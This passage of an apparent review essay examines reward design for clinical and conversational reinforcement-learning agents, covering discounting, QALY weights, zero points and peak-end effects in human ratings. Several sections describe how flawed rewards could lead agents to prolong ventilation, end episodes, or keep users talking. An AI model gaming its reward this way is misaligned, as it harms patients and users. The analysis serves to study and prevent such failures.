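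People often defend discounting by interpreting γ as the chance that the process continues. This defense doesn't work if the simulated patients already die at realistic rates, because the agent then counts the risk of death twice. If γ is 0.95 and a patient has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, the agent plans as if that chance were 85.5 percent.

Nanayakkara avoids the double counting by using survival probability as the discount factor. The agent recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care, and it receives a reward of 1 when a patient leaves the unit alive and 0 at every other step. Each hour's discount factor is the estimated chance that the patient survives that hour, given their condition and treatment. The value of a treatment is then the probability that the patient leaves intensive care alive, which a doctor can understand and check.

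Nanayakkara compared this agent with a standard one that received +1 for a release and −1 for a death, using the records of 18,472 patients, of whom 1,828 died. The standard agent's values looked wrong, because the median for patients within 24 hours of death was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 (the lowest value it gave) to 1 (the highest). The survival-based values distinguished much more clearly between patients who died and those who lived. Nanayakkara acknowledges that an agent can overestimate every value and still rank treatments correctly, so this result is more about how far a doctor could trust the values than about how good the treatments were. The reward also treats all survivors alike, although many leave with a shorter life expectancy.

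Builders who need a low γ for training can still choose the final agent without it. They can train several agents with whatever settings work, simulate the patients' lives under each one, and compare the agents by QALYs, either undiscounted or discounted at a rate they are willing to defend. This won't find a good policy that none of the agents learned, but it will show how much worse patients fare because of the training setting.

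### When the agent can change how long things last

Plans A and B have fixed lengths, but many agents can prolong or end an episode. The rule for adding up rewards then determines whether they have a reason to do so.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | What it can encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9 | 10 | Prolonging episodes if rewards are positive, ending them if rewards are negative |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.95 | 7.22 | 6.42 | Taking benefits early and leaving harm for later |
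| Average per year lived | 0.9 | 0.5 | Stopping at a high point |
| Total over the first 10 years | 9 | 5 | Ignoring everything after year 10 |

A total of positive rewards favors longer episodes. This is what a doctor wants when the episode is a life, but not when it is time on a ventilator, where each extra day adds to the risk of infection and lung injury. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, designed a reward for ventilator settings with this problem in mind. At each step, the agent receives

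range − 1 + w × VFD/30.

The range term is the weighted share of seven measurements, such as blood pH and heart rate, that are within safe limits, so it lies between 0 and 1. On its own, this term would reward the agent for keeping a stable patient on the ventilator, so the formula subtracts 1 at every step. VFD stands for ventilator-free days, the number of the first 30 days that the patient spends alive and off the ventilator, and the weight w sets how much those days count.

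The subtraction creates the opposite danger, because a perfect step now earns 0 and any other step earns less. The first two terms alone would therefore reward the agent for ending ventilation by any means, including the patient's death. The third term is meant to prevent this. A patient who dies on the ventilator has no ventilator-free days, while one who comes off after 5 days and stays off has 25. If doctors have to put the patient back on the ventilator, only the days off it before then count, which discourages taking patients off too early.

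How often the agent receives the third term also matters. Yousuf and colleagues considered giving it once, at the end, but chose to give it at every step so that it would balance the range term. Suppose each step is one day, w is 1 and every measurement stays in range. Without discounting, 5 days on the ventilator then earn 5 × 25/30, or 4.17, while 15 days earn 15 × 15/30, or 7.5. This gives the agent an incentive to prolong ventilation, although the researchers' primary objective is to shorten it. Giving the term only at the end would earn 0.83 for 5 days and 0.5 for 15, correctly favoring the shorter ventilation. The incentive to prolong ventilation is an inference from the formula, and the researchers did not report the agent acting on it. Discounting would weaken this incentive, and so would their training method, which learns from past records and penalizes actions that clinicians rarely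 took.

Negative rewards can make death the best outcome. Suppose a builder scores each year of life by the health lost, as the quality weight minus 1. Plan A then totals −1 and Plan B −10, while a patient who dies immediately scores 0. The builder can fix this by also subtracting 1 for each year after death until year 20. Immediate death then scores −20, Plan A −11 and Plan B −10, which ranks them in the same order as their QALYs.

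The repair works because every episode now has the same number of steps. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that reward numbers have meaning only through the preferences they represent. Doubling every reward changes no preference, but adding the same constant to every step adds more to longer episodes, so it can change which episode is best. For example, if the builder subtracts 0.2 from each year's quality weight, Plan A leads by 7 to 6.

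Dividing the total by the number of years removes any reason to prolong an episode, but it also removes the value of living longer. A patient who lives one year at 0.9 and then five at 0.6 gains 3.9 QALYs, an average of 0.65 per year. Stopping after the first year would raise the average to 0.9. In an app, the same rule would encourage an agent to end the session right after the best video.

Reinforcement-learning researchers also use averages for tasks that never end, such as controlling a power grid, where the agent can't raise its score by stopping. But if the average includes endless zeros after death, every mortal patient's average is 0. Bowling and colleagues describe a standard way to break such ties by comparing the total amounts by which rewards exceed the long-run average. For Plans A and B, these amounts are 9 and 10, which are the plans' QALY totals.

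A fixed horizon limits the calculation and the data required, but nothing that happens after it affects the score. Plan B overtakes Plan A only if the count runs for more than 18 years. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of drugs that remove excess fluid from patients who have trouble breathing, uses a horizon of eight days. The agent receives 100 if the patient leaves the hospital alive and −100 if the patient dies, so a death on day nine does not change the score. The researchers also set γ at 0.99 a day, which makes the penalty for a death 7 percent smaller if it comes a week later. They say that their objective "roughly corresponds" to reducing the overall death rate, which is fair for deaths within the eight days.

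### Objectives with different time preferences

Many systems pursue several goals at once, and people may discount these goals differently. Pitis shows what can go wrong with an example about work and play. Each day of play has a reward of 0.5 with γ = 0.5, because the pleasure is mostly about today. Each day of work has a reward of 0.3 with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value today |
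|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work forever. The next morning, the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it again decides to play for just one day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. A treatment agent could fall into a similar pattern if it combined long-term survival with comfort, which a patient might value mostly in the present. Every month, it might recommend putting off a painful operation until the next month.

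Pitis proves that this problem extends beyond the example. The proof has three main requirements for the combined objective. It must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, be dynamically consistent (today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's), and be indifferent between two plans whenever every separate goal is. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the first and third requirements make the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. Pitis then applies the one-step recursion both to the sum and to its parts. The results can agree only if every goal has the same discount factor as the combined objective. Otherwise, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can meet the requirements.

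The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies every goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after the first day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The method adds only one number per goal to the agent's state.

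However, this makes the first day's preferences binding forever. After ten years with an illness, a patient may no longer weigh comfort against survival as they did at the start. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the influence of old weights gradually fades. In a version of the example where the agent comes to value occasional play, under one setting it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, about 3 percent less than the 3.200 for sticking to the original plan.

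A builder can avoid the problem by using one discount factor for everything, and Pitis confirms that ordinary rewards are then sufficient. But this overrides anyone who would discount the future differently. Using a single factor is easier to defend when all the goals belong to one patient than when an agent serves several people.

### What clinical agents are paid for

Many clinical agents have rewards based on survival and bedside measurements instead of quality weights. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives −1 at the end if the patient died within 90 days and +1 otherwise. Because this single reward comes so late, the researchers add earlier ones for improvements in driving pressure, which relates to how hard the machine pushes air into the lungs, and in APACHE-II, a score of how ill the patient is. Yousuf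 and colleagues criticize such combinations because either part can swamp the other, depending on their relative size. They also consider death a poor measure of ventilation, since it depends heavily on the underlying disease.

An agent rewarded for QALYs receives 0.9 for every year a patient spends at 0.9, whereas an agent rewarded for changes in the score receives something when the patient improves and nothing while the patient stays well. Without discounting, the changes add up to the difference between the first score and the last, so the total does not depend on how long the patient spends at each score. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that rewards of this kind suit preferences that depend only on where a process starts and ends. They may be reasonable for a few days in intensive care, where the aim is to get the patient out in good condition, but they would be a poor way to value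 the years afterwards.

Builders can also put judgments about time into the code. *medR* (2026) constructs rewards for clinical agents from functions that score the patient's state. Its example for ventilation combines seven measurements. Some, such as blood pH, should stay in a middle range, while others, such as lactate, should be as low as possible. The example also specifies an exponential decay with a half-life of 48 hours, which a doctor would have to read the program to find out.

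The exchange rates are easier to see in EpiCare, a simulated benchmark that *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses to test treatment strategies. The agent receives 64 for remission, −64 for an adverse event and between −1 and −4 for each treatment. One remission therefore offsets the penalties for 16 to 64 treatments, or for one adverse event. These rewards include no term for how long the remission lasts.

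Some older designs have more serious flaws. Maass and Kim (2017), in *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities*, rated side effects and tumor growth from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning death from that cause. The final reward in their base case is the average of two scores, one for each rating, calculated as 100 × (1 − (rating/10)²). A patient who dies of the tumor without side effects scores 50, while a living patient with a rating of 8 on both scales scores 36. The formula should multiply the two scores; because it adds them, a dead patient gets credit for having no side effects.

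The most direct trade-off between time and quality is in a study of sepsis treatment by Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* They trained agents on the records of 7,956 patients to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Their baseline reward was the fall in the log-odds of death within 30 days, as a separate model predicted it:

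r = −log(f′/(1−f′)) + log(f/(1−f)),

where f is the predicted probability before the step and f′ the probability after it. If the risk falls from 50 to 10 percent, the undiscounted rewards add up to about 2.2, whether the recovery takes one day or ten.

Lu and colleagues also tried long-term rewards that combined the hours a patient survived with the SOFA score at the end of the stay. SOFA measures organ failure, and higher scores are worse. Only survival time mattered when a constant, C, was large, but a small C made organ failure matter a lot among patients who lived for more than a year. They did not look for a correct value of C, because different values represent different priorities among health outcomes.

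At every value of C, the agents recommended high doses of fluid more often than the baseline agent did, and at C = 100 they recommended the maximum dose 40 percent of the time. The policies also varied considerably from one value of C to another. Some of that variation may be noise, because agents with long-term rewards also differed more when the researchers retrained them from new random starting points. A team that changes C and sees different doses would need to train several agents at each value before attributing the difference to C.

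Lu and colleagues found a clearer problem when the patient's state left out earlier treatment. The agent then recommended drugs to raise blood pressure at every time point. These drugs can do cumulative harm that doesn't show up in the next hour's measurements, so an agent without data on earlier doses will tend to overestimate the benefit of the next one. Even a well-chosen reward can therefore produce harmful advice if the state omits something that determines how the patient will fare. Three earlier sepsis studies had also left out treatment history.

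## Measuring quality and fixing the zero point

Health economists get weights like the 0.9 and 0.5 for Plans A and B from three main kinds of question. One person can give a different number for each kind without being inconsistent.

### Three ways to ask

Time trade-off measures quality of life by how much length of life people would give up to improve it. In *Comparing EQ-5D-5L, PROPr, SF-6D and TTO utilities*, Szabó, Brodszky and Rencz (2024) asked 120 people with chronic skin diseases to imagine living ten more years in their current health. The patients then said how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest in full health. If someone would give up four years, their current health has a weight of (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6.

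This calculation is right only for people who value every year equally. Suppose a patient considers a year with the condition half as good as a healthy year, but discounts future years with γ = 0.97. The years this patient gives up are the last ones, which count least, so the patient would accept 4.6 healthy years instead of 5, and the method would give a weight of 0.46.

The standard gamble uses a risky choice instead. A person chooses between ten years in the condition for certain and a treatment that gives ten healthy years with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person is indifferent, and that value of p is the condition's weight. The method assumes people are risk neutral about QALYs, which Broome finds about as implausible as the assumption that they don't discount.

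His example is a woman called Amanda, who values all years equally. She considers ten years in a certain condition as good as five healthy years, so the condition's weight is 0.5. But she dislikes risk, and when she chooses between gambles she maximizes the average of the square root of her QALYs. Ten years in the condition are then worth √5 ≈ 2.24, ten healthy years are worth √10 ≈ 3.16, and death is worth 0. If she can choose between ten years in the condition and a gamble that gives her ten healthy years with probability p and death otherwise, she is indifferent when p × 3.16 = 2.24, so the gamble gives a weight of 0.71.

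If Amanda's true weights for Plans A and B are 0.9 and 0.5, the gamble would give 0.95 and 0.71. Multiplied by years, these give scores of 9.5 for Plan A and 14.1 for Plan B, so Plan B's lead grows from 1 to more than 4.5 only because Amanda is cautious. The mistake is to multiply weights that include her aversion to risk by durations that don't. If the builder also took the square root of the years, the scores would be 3.00 and 3.16, the square roots of 9 and 10, and using her gamble weights would be harmless.

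Some economists defend the gamble by arguing that a rational person always picks the option with the highest expected good. If so, choices between gambles show how much better one outcome is than another, and ten years in Amanda's condition are 0.71 times as good as ten healthy years. Broome thinks it far more plausible that they are half as good and that Amanda avoids gambles. He adds that the argument wouldn't justify the method even if it were correct, because her good would then be the square root of her QALYs, and multiplying years by 0.71 doesn't give that result.

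Direct rating asks people to score conditions on a numerical scale. In one version that Broome quotes, people imagine a lifetime in each of several situations, place the most desirable at 100 and the least desirable at 0, and space out the others to match how much better or worse they seem. Discounting and risk aversion don't distort the answers, but respondents have to judge how good a condition is, and Broome says that how far to trust their judgment depends on their qualifications to make it. The 0 on this scale is also only the worst item on the list. Star ratings for apps and videos have the same weakness, since one star means that a user disliked something, not necessarily that the user would have been better off without it.

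### The zero point and what lies below it

A misplaced zero point can reverse a choice, as when subtracting 0.2 from every year's weight put Plan A ahead of Plan B. Any subtraction larger than 0.1 does the same, because it applies to twenty years under Plan B but only ten under Plan A.

The zero belongs at what Broome calls the valueless quality, which a person would be equally willing to live through or not. Time trade-off locates this point without extra work, because respondents can give up all ten years. But they can't give up more than ten, so someone who thinks a condition is worse than being dead can't express that by answering the ordinary question.

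Interviewers then switch to lead-time trade-off, which *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* (Bailey, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) used alongside ordinary time trade-off. The respondent compares t healthy years with ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad condition. At the point of indifference, t = 10 + 10v, where v is the condition's weight, so v = (t − 10)/10. Someone who is indifferent at four healthy years gives the condition a weight of −0.6. The lowest possible weight is −1, at t = 0. The calculation again assumes additive separability, which here means that the ten good years make the ten that follow neither easier nor harder to bear.

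EQ-5D-5L, the questionnaire in this study, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels of severity, giving 3,125 possible conditions. Bailey and colleagues interviewed 1,079 adults, each of whom valued ten conditions, and fitted a formula to estimate values for the rest. The formula starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem. Someone with slight difficulty walking (0.027), moderate difficulty with usual activities (0.065), extreme pain (0.480) and severe anxiety (0.161) has a weight of 0.267.

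About 19 percent of the answers were negative, and 6 percent were exactly −1. The researchers used a statistical model that treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", because the procedure allows nothing lower. The worst condition, with the most severe problems in all five areas, had a value of −0.563. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* (Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues, 2026) used the same questionnaire in 1,200 interviews and estimated a value of −0.733. A year in that condition therefore cancels out almost nine months of full health by the Nigerian weights and less than seven by the Trinidadian ones.

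Some critics object to any negative weights as discrimination against disabled people, but even those who accept them can't be sure which conditions should have them. Trinidad and Tobago's previous weights, converted from an older version of the questionnaire, put 21 conditions below zero, while the new weights put 236 there. The two sets differ by 0.157 on average, more than the 0.1 shift that reverses the ranking of Plans A and B. An agent that adds up these weights has a reason to prolong a condition just above zero and to cut short one just below it, so the new survey reversed what such an agent should do for more than two hundred conditions.

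### Choices that leave the zero out

Choosing between two conditions is easier than finding a point of indifference, so researchers also run choice experiments. Bailey and colleagues gave each person 12 pairs of conditions, without durations, and asked which condition in each pair was better. The answers show how far apart the conditions are, but they fit equally well if every weight is 0.2 lower. The researchers therefore combined these answers with the trade-off answers, which have a zero point.

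Others have tried to find the zero point by adding death to the list of options and counting how often people choose it. In *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) tested this approach by surveying people aged 65 and over. Each respondent considered 16 descriptions of a life. If one seemed worse than their own life, the interviewer asked whether it was still "a life worth living".

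The usual statistical model assumes that every choice is partly random, so a person comparing a very bad life with death will sometimes pick each. Someone who believes that life is always worth living never picks death, and the model can match this only by placing death infinitely far below every other option. Only 26 percent of respondents clearly fitted the model's assumptions, and at least 14 percent clearly violated them. When Flynn and colleagues resampled the data to vary the share of people who never chose death, the values of the worst lives could come out positive or negative. The survey measured what older people are able to do and enjoy, and its designers never meant it to produce QALYs, but the problem would arise with any questionnaire. Flynn and colleagues conclude that only tasks in which both length and quality vary can reflect everyone's preferences.

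### The unidentified constant in reward learning

Reward models can have the same gap. When people compare two clips of an agent's behavior, as in Christiano and colleagues' work on Atari games, the usual model assumes that

P(clip 1 is preferred) = logistic(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2).

The logistic function turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 percent and a large difference into near certainty. If both clips have n steps, adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises both sums by nc and leaves their difference unchanged. For example, if one clip shows a year at quality 0.9 and the other a year at 0.5, the difference is 0.4 and the model predicts that 60 percent of raters will prefer the first. It makes the same prediction from rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, or −0.1 and −0.5. No number of comparisons between clips of equal length can show which of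 these three pairs is right.

The constant matters once the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. In the table below, all six rows fit the raters' comparisons equally well, and immediate death scores 0.

| Constant added to each year | Plan A | Plan B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 12 | 16 | Plan B |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | Plan B |
| −0.1 | 8 | 8 | Either plan |
| −0.2 | 7 | 6 | Plan A |
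| −0.6 | 3 | −2 | Plan A |
| −1 | −1 | −10 | Immediate death |

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead of −1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, even though the comparisons are equally likely under either reward. In their own experiments, which used simple grid worlds where episodes could end at different times, the standard method performed "catastrophically poorly" with both human and simulated raters unless they corrected for this problem.

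Many developers avoid the problem by making every episode the same length. The constant is then harmless, but the agent also can't learn anything about the value of lasting longer. Another remedy, the counterpart of putting death at zero, is to add steps with a reward of 0 after each episode ends and include some of them in the clips. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) found that this moved the learned numbers only part of the way to the right level. The simulated raters preferred clips with better decisions, so the best action in any situation should have scored exactly 0. If the errors gave some loop of actions a positive total, the agent could gain by repeating it forever, and if every loop had a negative total, the agent would end the episode whether or not it should. According to the paper, an arbitrary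 bias for or against ending often remains.

A third remedy is to have raters compare clips of different lengths. This follows from Flynn and colleagues' advice, although applying that advice to reward models is an inference. If one clip has ten steps and the other twenty, adding a constant c to the reward for every step changes the difference between their totals by 10c, so the raters' choices contain information about c. But these choices help only if raters give duration its proper weight.

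Raters may also be judging something other than total reward. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened, but most people would probably prefer the second. In a delivery game with raters from an online job site, a model based on how far each clip fell short of the best possible decisions predicted people's choices better than one based on total reward.

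If people judge this way, the learned number can't serve as a quality weight. A year in which a doctor does everything possible for a patient scores 0, whether the best achievable quality is 0.9 or 0.5. Twenty such years also score 0, so the total doesn't measure how long or how well the patient lives.

### One score for a whole response

A chatbot's reward model usually gives each complete reply a single score. During training, the chatbot receives 0 for every word or word fragment until the last one, when it receives the whole score. Adding a constant to the score raises it equally for long and short replies, so the lack of a fixed zero point doesn't favor either.

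The problem returns if a developer trains the chatbot on the total score for a conversation, because the constant is added once for each reply. If typical scores are above zero, the chatbot can raise its total by keeping the user talking, and if they are below zero, it can do so by ending the conversation. Comparisons of single replies can't determine where the zero should be. Knox and colleagues show that they can't determine the discount factor either, because there is no later step to discount. Developers in effect set γ to 0 by optimizing each reply separately, a choice that the 2023 paper calls unexplained for systems that hold conversations.

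*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the single score to whole episodes. A person puts each episode into one of several ranked categories instead of comparing clips. The reward can then depend on the entire history, so the method doesn't need to assume that value adds up step by step. However, the rater has to combine duration and quality mentally, and psychologists have found that people often ignore how long an experience lasted when they look back on it.

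### Peak, end and duration

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had volunteers hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. The warmer water was still painful, but distinctly less so for most of them. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

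The peak-end rule can explain this choice. Under this rule, people remember an experience roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last. A sum of momentary pain can't explain the choice, because the longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one and more. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute of both trials, and in the longer trial it then falls steadily to 5 over the next half minute. Summed over each second, the pain totals 480 for the short trial and 675 for the long one, but the average of peak and end is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. Psychologists call this disregard for how long an experience lasts duration neglect.

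Patients' memories of medical procedures follow a similar pattern. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) recorded patients' pain in real time and later asked them how much they had felt in total. The answers correlated strongly with the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. Colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013), but patients didn't remember the long ones as particularly unpleasant.

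That study could show only a correlation, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the pain of their final moments 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and the unpleasantness of the whole procedure 4.4, compared with 4.9. The trial confirms that a milder ending improves the memory of a real procedure, though only by half a point on a ten-point scale.

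Duration neglect also has limits. It concerns how people judge past experiences, whereas time trade-off questions state the number of years, and respondents take that number into account. The students in Stockholm and Rotterdam, for example, gave up the same fraction on average whether the question specified 10 years or 30. People also evaluate an experience differently when they see it as one continuous stretch than when they divide it into separate events. A rater who scores a video after watching it is more like the colonoscopy patient than the student with a questionnaire, but this may not hold if the rater sees "20 minutes" printed beside the clip.

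### What a reward model learns from such raters

Most reward models for clips assume that raters judge each step separately and then add up the results accurately. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, acknowledge that this assumption is mathematically convenient but has little psychological support, and that raters may violate it by following the peak-end rule. In their experiments, they looped the two videos side by side with no time limit so that raters could review every part. Bewley and Lecue expected this to reduce the effect only partly.

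The cold-water trials show how badly the assumption could go wrong. Suppose a reward model learns from people who prefer the longer trial, and its reward depends only on the current temperature of the water. The first 60 seconds are the same in both trials, so the model can fit the preference only by giving the last 30 seconds a positive total. This places a painful experience above the zero point, and an agent trained on the model would increase its reward by keeping people's hands in the water for as long as possible. This result follows from the volunteers' choice and the summing formula, but nobody has reported testing it in an experiment.

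Raters who ignore duration completely would cause a different error. If they are indifferent between ten and twenty minutes of the same quality, the sums for the two clips must be equal, so each minute must be worth 0. This holds at every level of quality, yet the raters do prefer good clips to bad ones of equal length. No reward per minute can fit both kinds of judgment, so training would produce a compromise that depends on how many comparisons of each kind the data contain.

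A more flexible model can avoid the contradiction. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that people judge each step independently. Its reward models can represent how one part of an episode affects the assessment of another, and they reconstructed the underlying rewards accurately on a range of tasks. If raters follow the peak-end rule, though, a more accurate model would reproduce that rule more faithfully. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the builder wants to maximize what people experience or what they remember.

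### A peak bias without any raters

An agent can overvalue peaks even when its rewards are correct. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) gave a small neural network two paths of ten steps each. The steady path had a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path had 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and 0 at the rest. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the steady path has a discounted return of 16.05 and the peak path 12.81, but under some settings the network valued the peak path more highly.

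The bias came from an interaction between eligibility traces and the way the network adjusted its weights. Eligibility traces pass credit for a reward back to earlier steps, and a setting called λ determines how far back. The network adjusted its weights in proportion to each error, so the single reward of 10 caused a much larger adjustment than any reward of 2. Because the network uses the same weights for both paths, these large adjustments distorted its estimates. The bias was strongest when λ was between 0.15 and 0.50. It disappeared when the researchers switched to RMSprop, an optimizer that scales down adjustments when errors have recently been large.

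Veselý and colleagues suggest that human memory may have its peak-end bias for a similar reason, but they tested only a network with 16 hidden units in one artificial environment. For builders, the result is mainly a reason to check the optimizer, since adaptive methods such as RMSprop are already common. Builders can do this easily by giving the agent a steady option and a spiky one with known totals and seeing which it values more.

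### Whose ratings, and when

Even with a perfect questionnaire, researchers must still decide who should fill it in. Szabó and colleagues asked skin patients how many years of their own lives they would trade for better health, and the average weight from their answers was 0.89. The patients also completed three standard questionnaires, which the researchers scored with weights from the American public. The averages were 0.79 for EQ-5D-5L, 0.76 for SF-6D and 0.47 for PROPr.

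Curing the average patient for ten years would gain 1.1 QALYs by the patients' own weights and 2.1 by the public's EQ-5D-5L weights. Extending that patient's life with the disease by one year would gain 0.89 QALYs by the patients' weights and 0.79 by the public's. Using the patients' weights instead of the public's therefore gives extending life a higher priority relative to curing the disease.

People who live with a condition know what it is like and how far they have adjusted to it, while members of the public can only guess. The usual objection to using patients' ratings is that some patients adjust by expecting less, so a builder who relied on those ratings would count lowered expectations as a reason not to help them. In countries with public health care, taxpayers can also claim a say in the ratings because they pay for the treatments.

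The skin study can't settle the dispute. It compares Hungarian patients with American weights, and the three public measures differ by up to 0.32, three times the gap between the patients and EQ-5D-5L. So which questionnaire is used can matter more than who answers it. Also, 65 percent of the patients wouldn't give up even six months of life for full health. Some may hardly have minded their condition, but others may refuse to trade away life whatever they would gain, like the people in Flynn and colleagues' survey who never chose death. Both groups get a weight of 1, which no treatment can raise.

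This reflects a disagreement about what makes a condition good or bad. Broome, crediting the economist Anthony Culyer, notes that QALYs don't settle it, since the weights could be based on how people feel, what they prefer or some objective principle. In the cold-water experiment, the first two give different answers. The shorter trial is better if feelings count, because it contains less pain, but the longer one is better if preferences count, because most volunteers chose it. Broome wouldn't accept that choice as final, since he argues that people who discount their own future sometimes prefer what is worse for them. The same objection applies to a choice based on a faulty memory.

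Memories still have consequences. In the colonoscopy trial, patients with the extended procedure were slightly more likely to return for another one in later years, and repeat examinations can detect cancer early. A doctor might reasonably accept a few more minutes of mild discomfort to make a return visit more likely. The builder of an AI system could assign a negative reward for each minute of discomfort and a separate one-off reward for the better chance that the patient returns. A single rating collected afterwards would merge the two, and the agent could learn that the discomfort itself was good.

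Remembered peaks can also mislead people who choose repeatedly. Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, modeled an agent that picks between two options and remembers only the best result each has produced. Picking an option more often gives it more chances to set a new record, which makes the agent pick it again. The agent can get stuck on the option with the lower average. Some randomness in its choices helps it escape, and for one common type of distribution there is an ideal amount of randomness. Someone who judges an app by its best moments could get stuck in the same way, and satisfaction surveys taken afterwards would record the user as content.

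Asking people during use would rely less on memory and could also supply the missing zero point. Broome's definition doesn't refer to death, so a builder could ask people whether they would rather have kept or skipped the last five minutes, or don't mind either way. Minutes they would rather have skipped get a negative weight, and minutes they are indifferent about get 0. But the answer depends on what else they could have been doing. A user waiting for a train and a user who is late for work may enjoy the same video equally and still set the zero at different points.

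## Auditing how language models trade time against quality

A chatbot's advice to patients can favor longer lives over better ones, or the reverse, even though developers don't normally give chatbots quality weights for conditions such as back pain. An auditor can estimate the implied exchange rate between length and quality of life from the chatbot's choices.

### Reading an exchange rate from choices

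Suppose an auditor describes the condition in Plan B and asks a model to choose between 20 years in that condition and a shorter life in full health. The auditor varies the number of healthy years, asks each question 50 times, and puts the healthy life first in half of them. The model might answer like this:

| Healthy years offered | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model chose them | 6 | 13 | 25 | 37 | 44 |

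A logistic curve fits these counts well. If x is the number of healthy years, the probability of choosing them is 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x)), with β₀ = −6 and β₁ = 0.5. The choice flips where this probability is 50 percent, at x = −β₀/β₁ = 12 years. The implied quality weight is 12/20, or 0.6, which makes Plan B worth 12 instead of 10.

This is a time trade-off with a model as the respondent, so it again assumes that every year counts equally. If value were instead proportional to T^0.72, the same flip point would imply a weight of 0.69. When the slope β₁ is close to 0, the model chooses the healthy life about equally often at every length, so the flip point is meaningless.

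A random-utility model can handle hundreds of unrelated outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, present two outcomes in both orders and require the answer "A" or "B". They assume that each outcome's utility varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

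where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Means of 1 and 0, with variances of 1, predict that the model will choose x 76 percent of the time. The researchers adjust the means and variances until the predictions match the choices as closely as possible. When an outcome is a quantity N of something, they also fit a curve of the form a ln(N) + b, which allows them to calculate how much of one thing is worth a given amount of another.

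### Longer lives against higher incomes

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans the same choices between life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The 28 basic stories described work, family, hobbies and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied the age at death from 60 to 90, and household income from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation. They also varied the year of death, and in some pairs they gave one person a hardship at work or good health before the final illness. The analysis covered 2,907 people and 29,748 choices, weighted to match the adult population. The model answered either with a single letter or after reasoning. It answered before the human results were public, so it could not have learned them in training.

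Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one 61 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The model agreed with a person's choice more often, about 66 percent of the time when it answered directly (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68 percent after reasoning (0.36).

Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. Shown the same pair four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random 30 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model's direct answers. Once they removed this noise, an average of 80 percent of people preferred the same story in a pair. The model picked the majority's choice in an estimated 86 percent of pairs when answering directly and 92 percent after reasoning. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 points, so the true figures could be considerably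 lower or as high as 100 percent.

Predicting people's choices is easier than matching the rate at which they trade one attribute for another. The table shows how strongly the model responded to each attribute, with the human response set at 1. Dividing the response to an attribute by the response to income gives that attribute's value in terms of income.

| | Direct answer | After reasoning |
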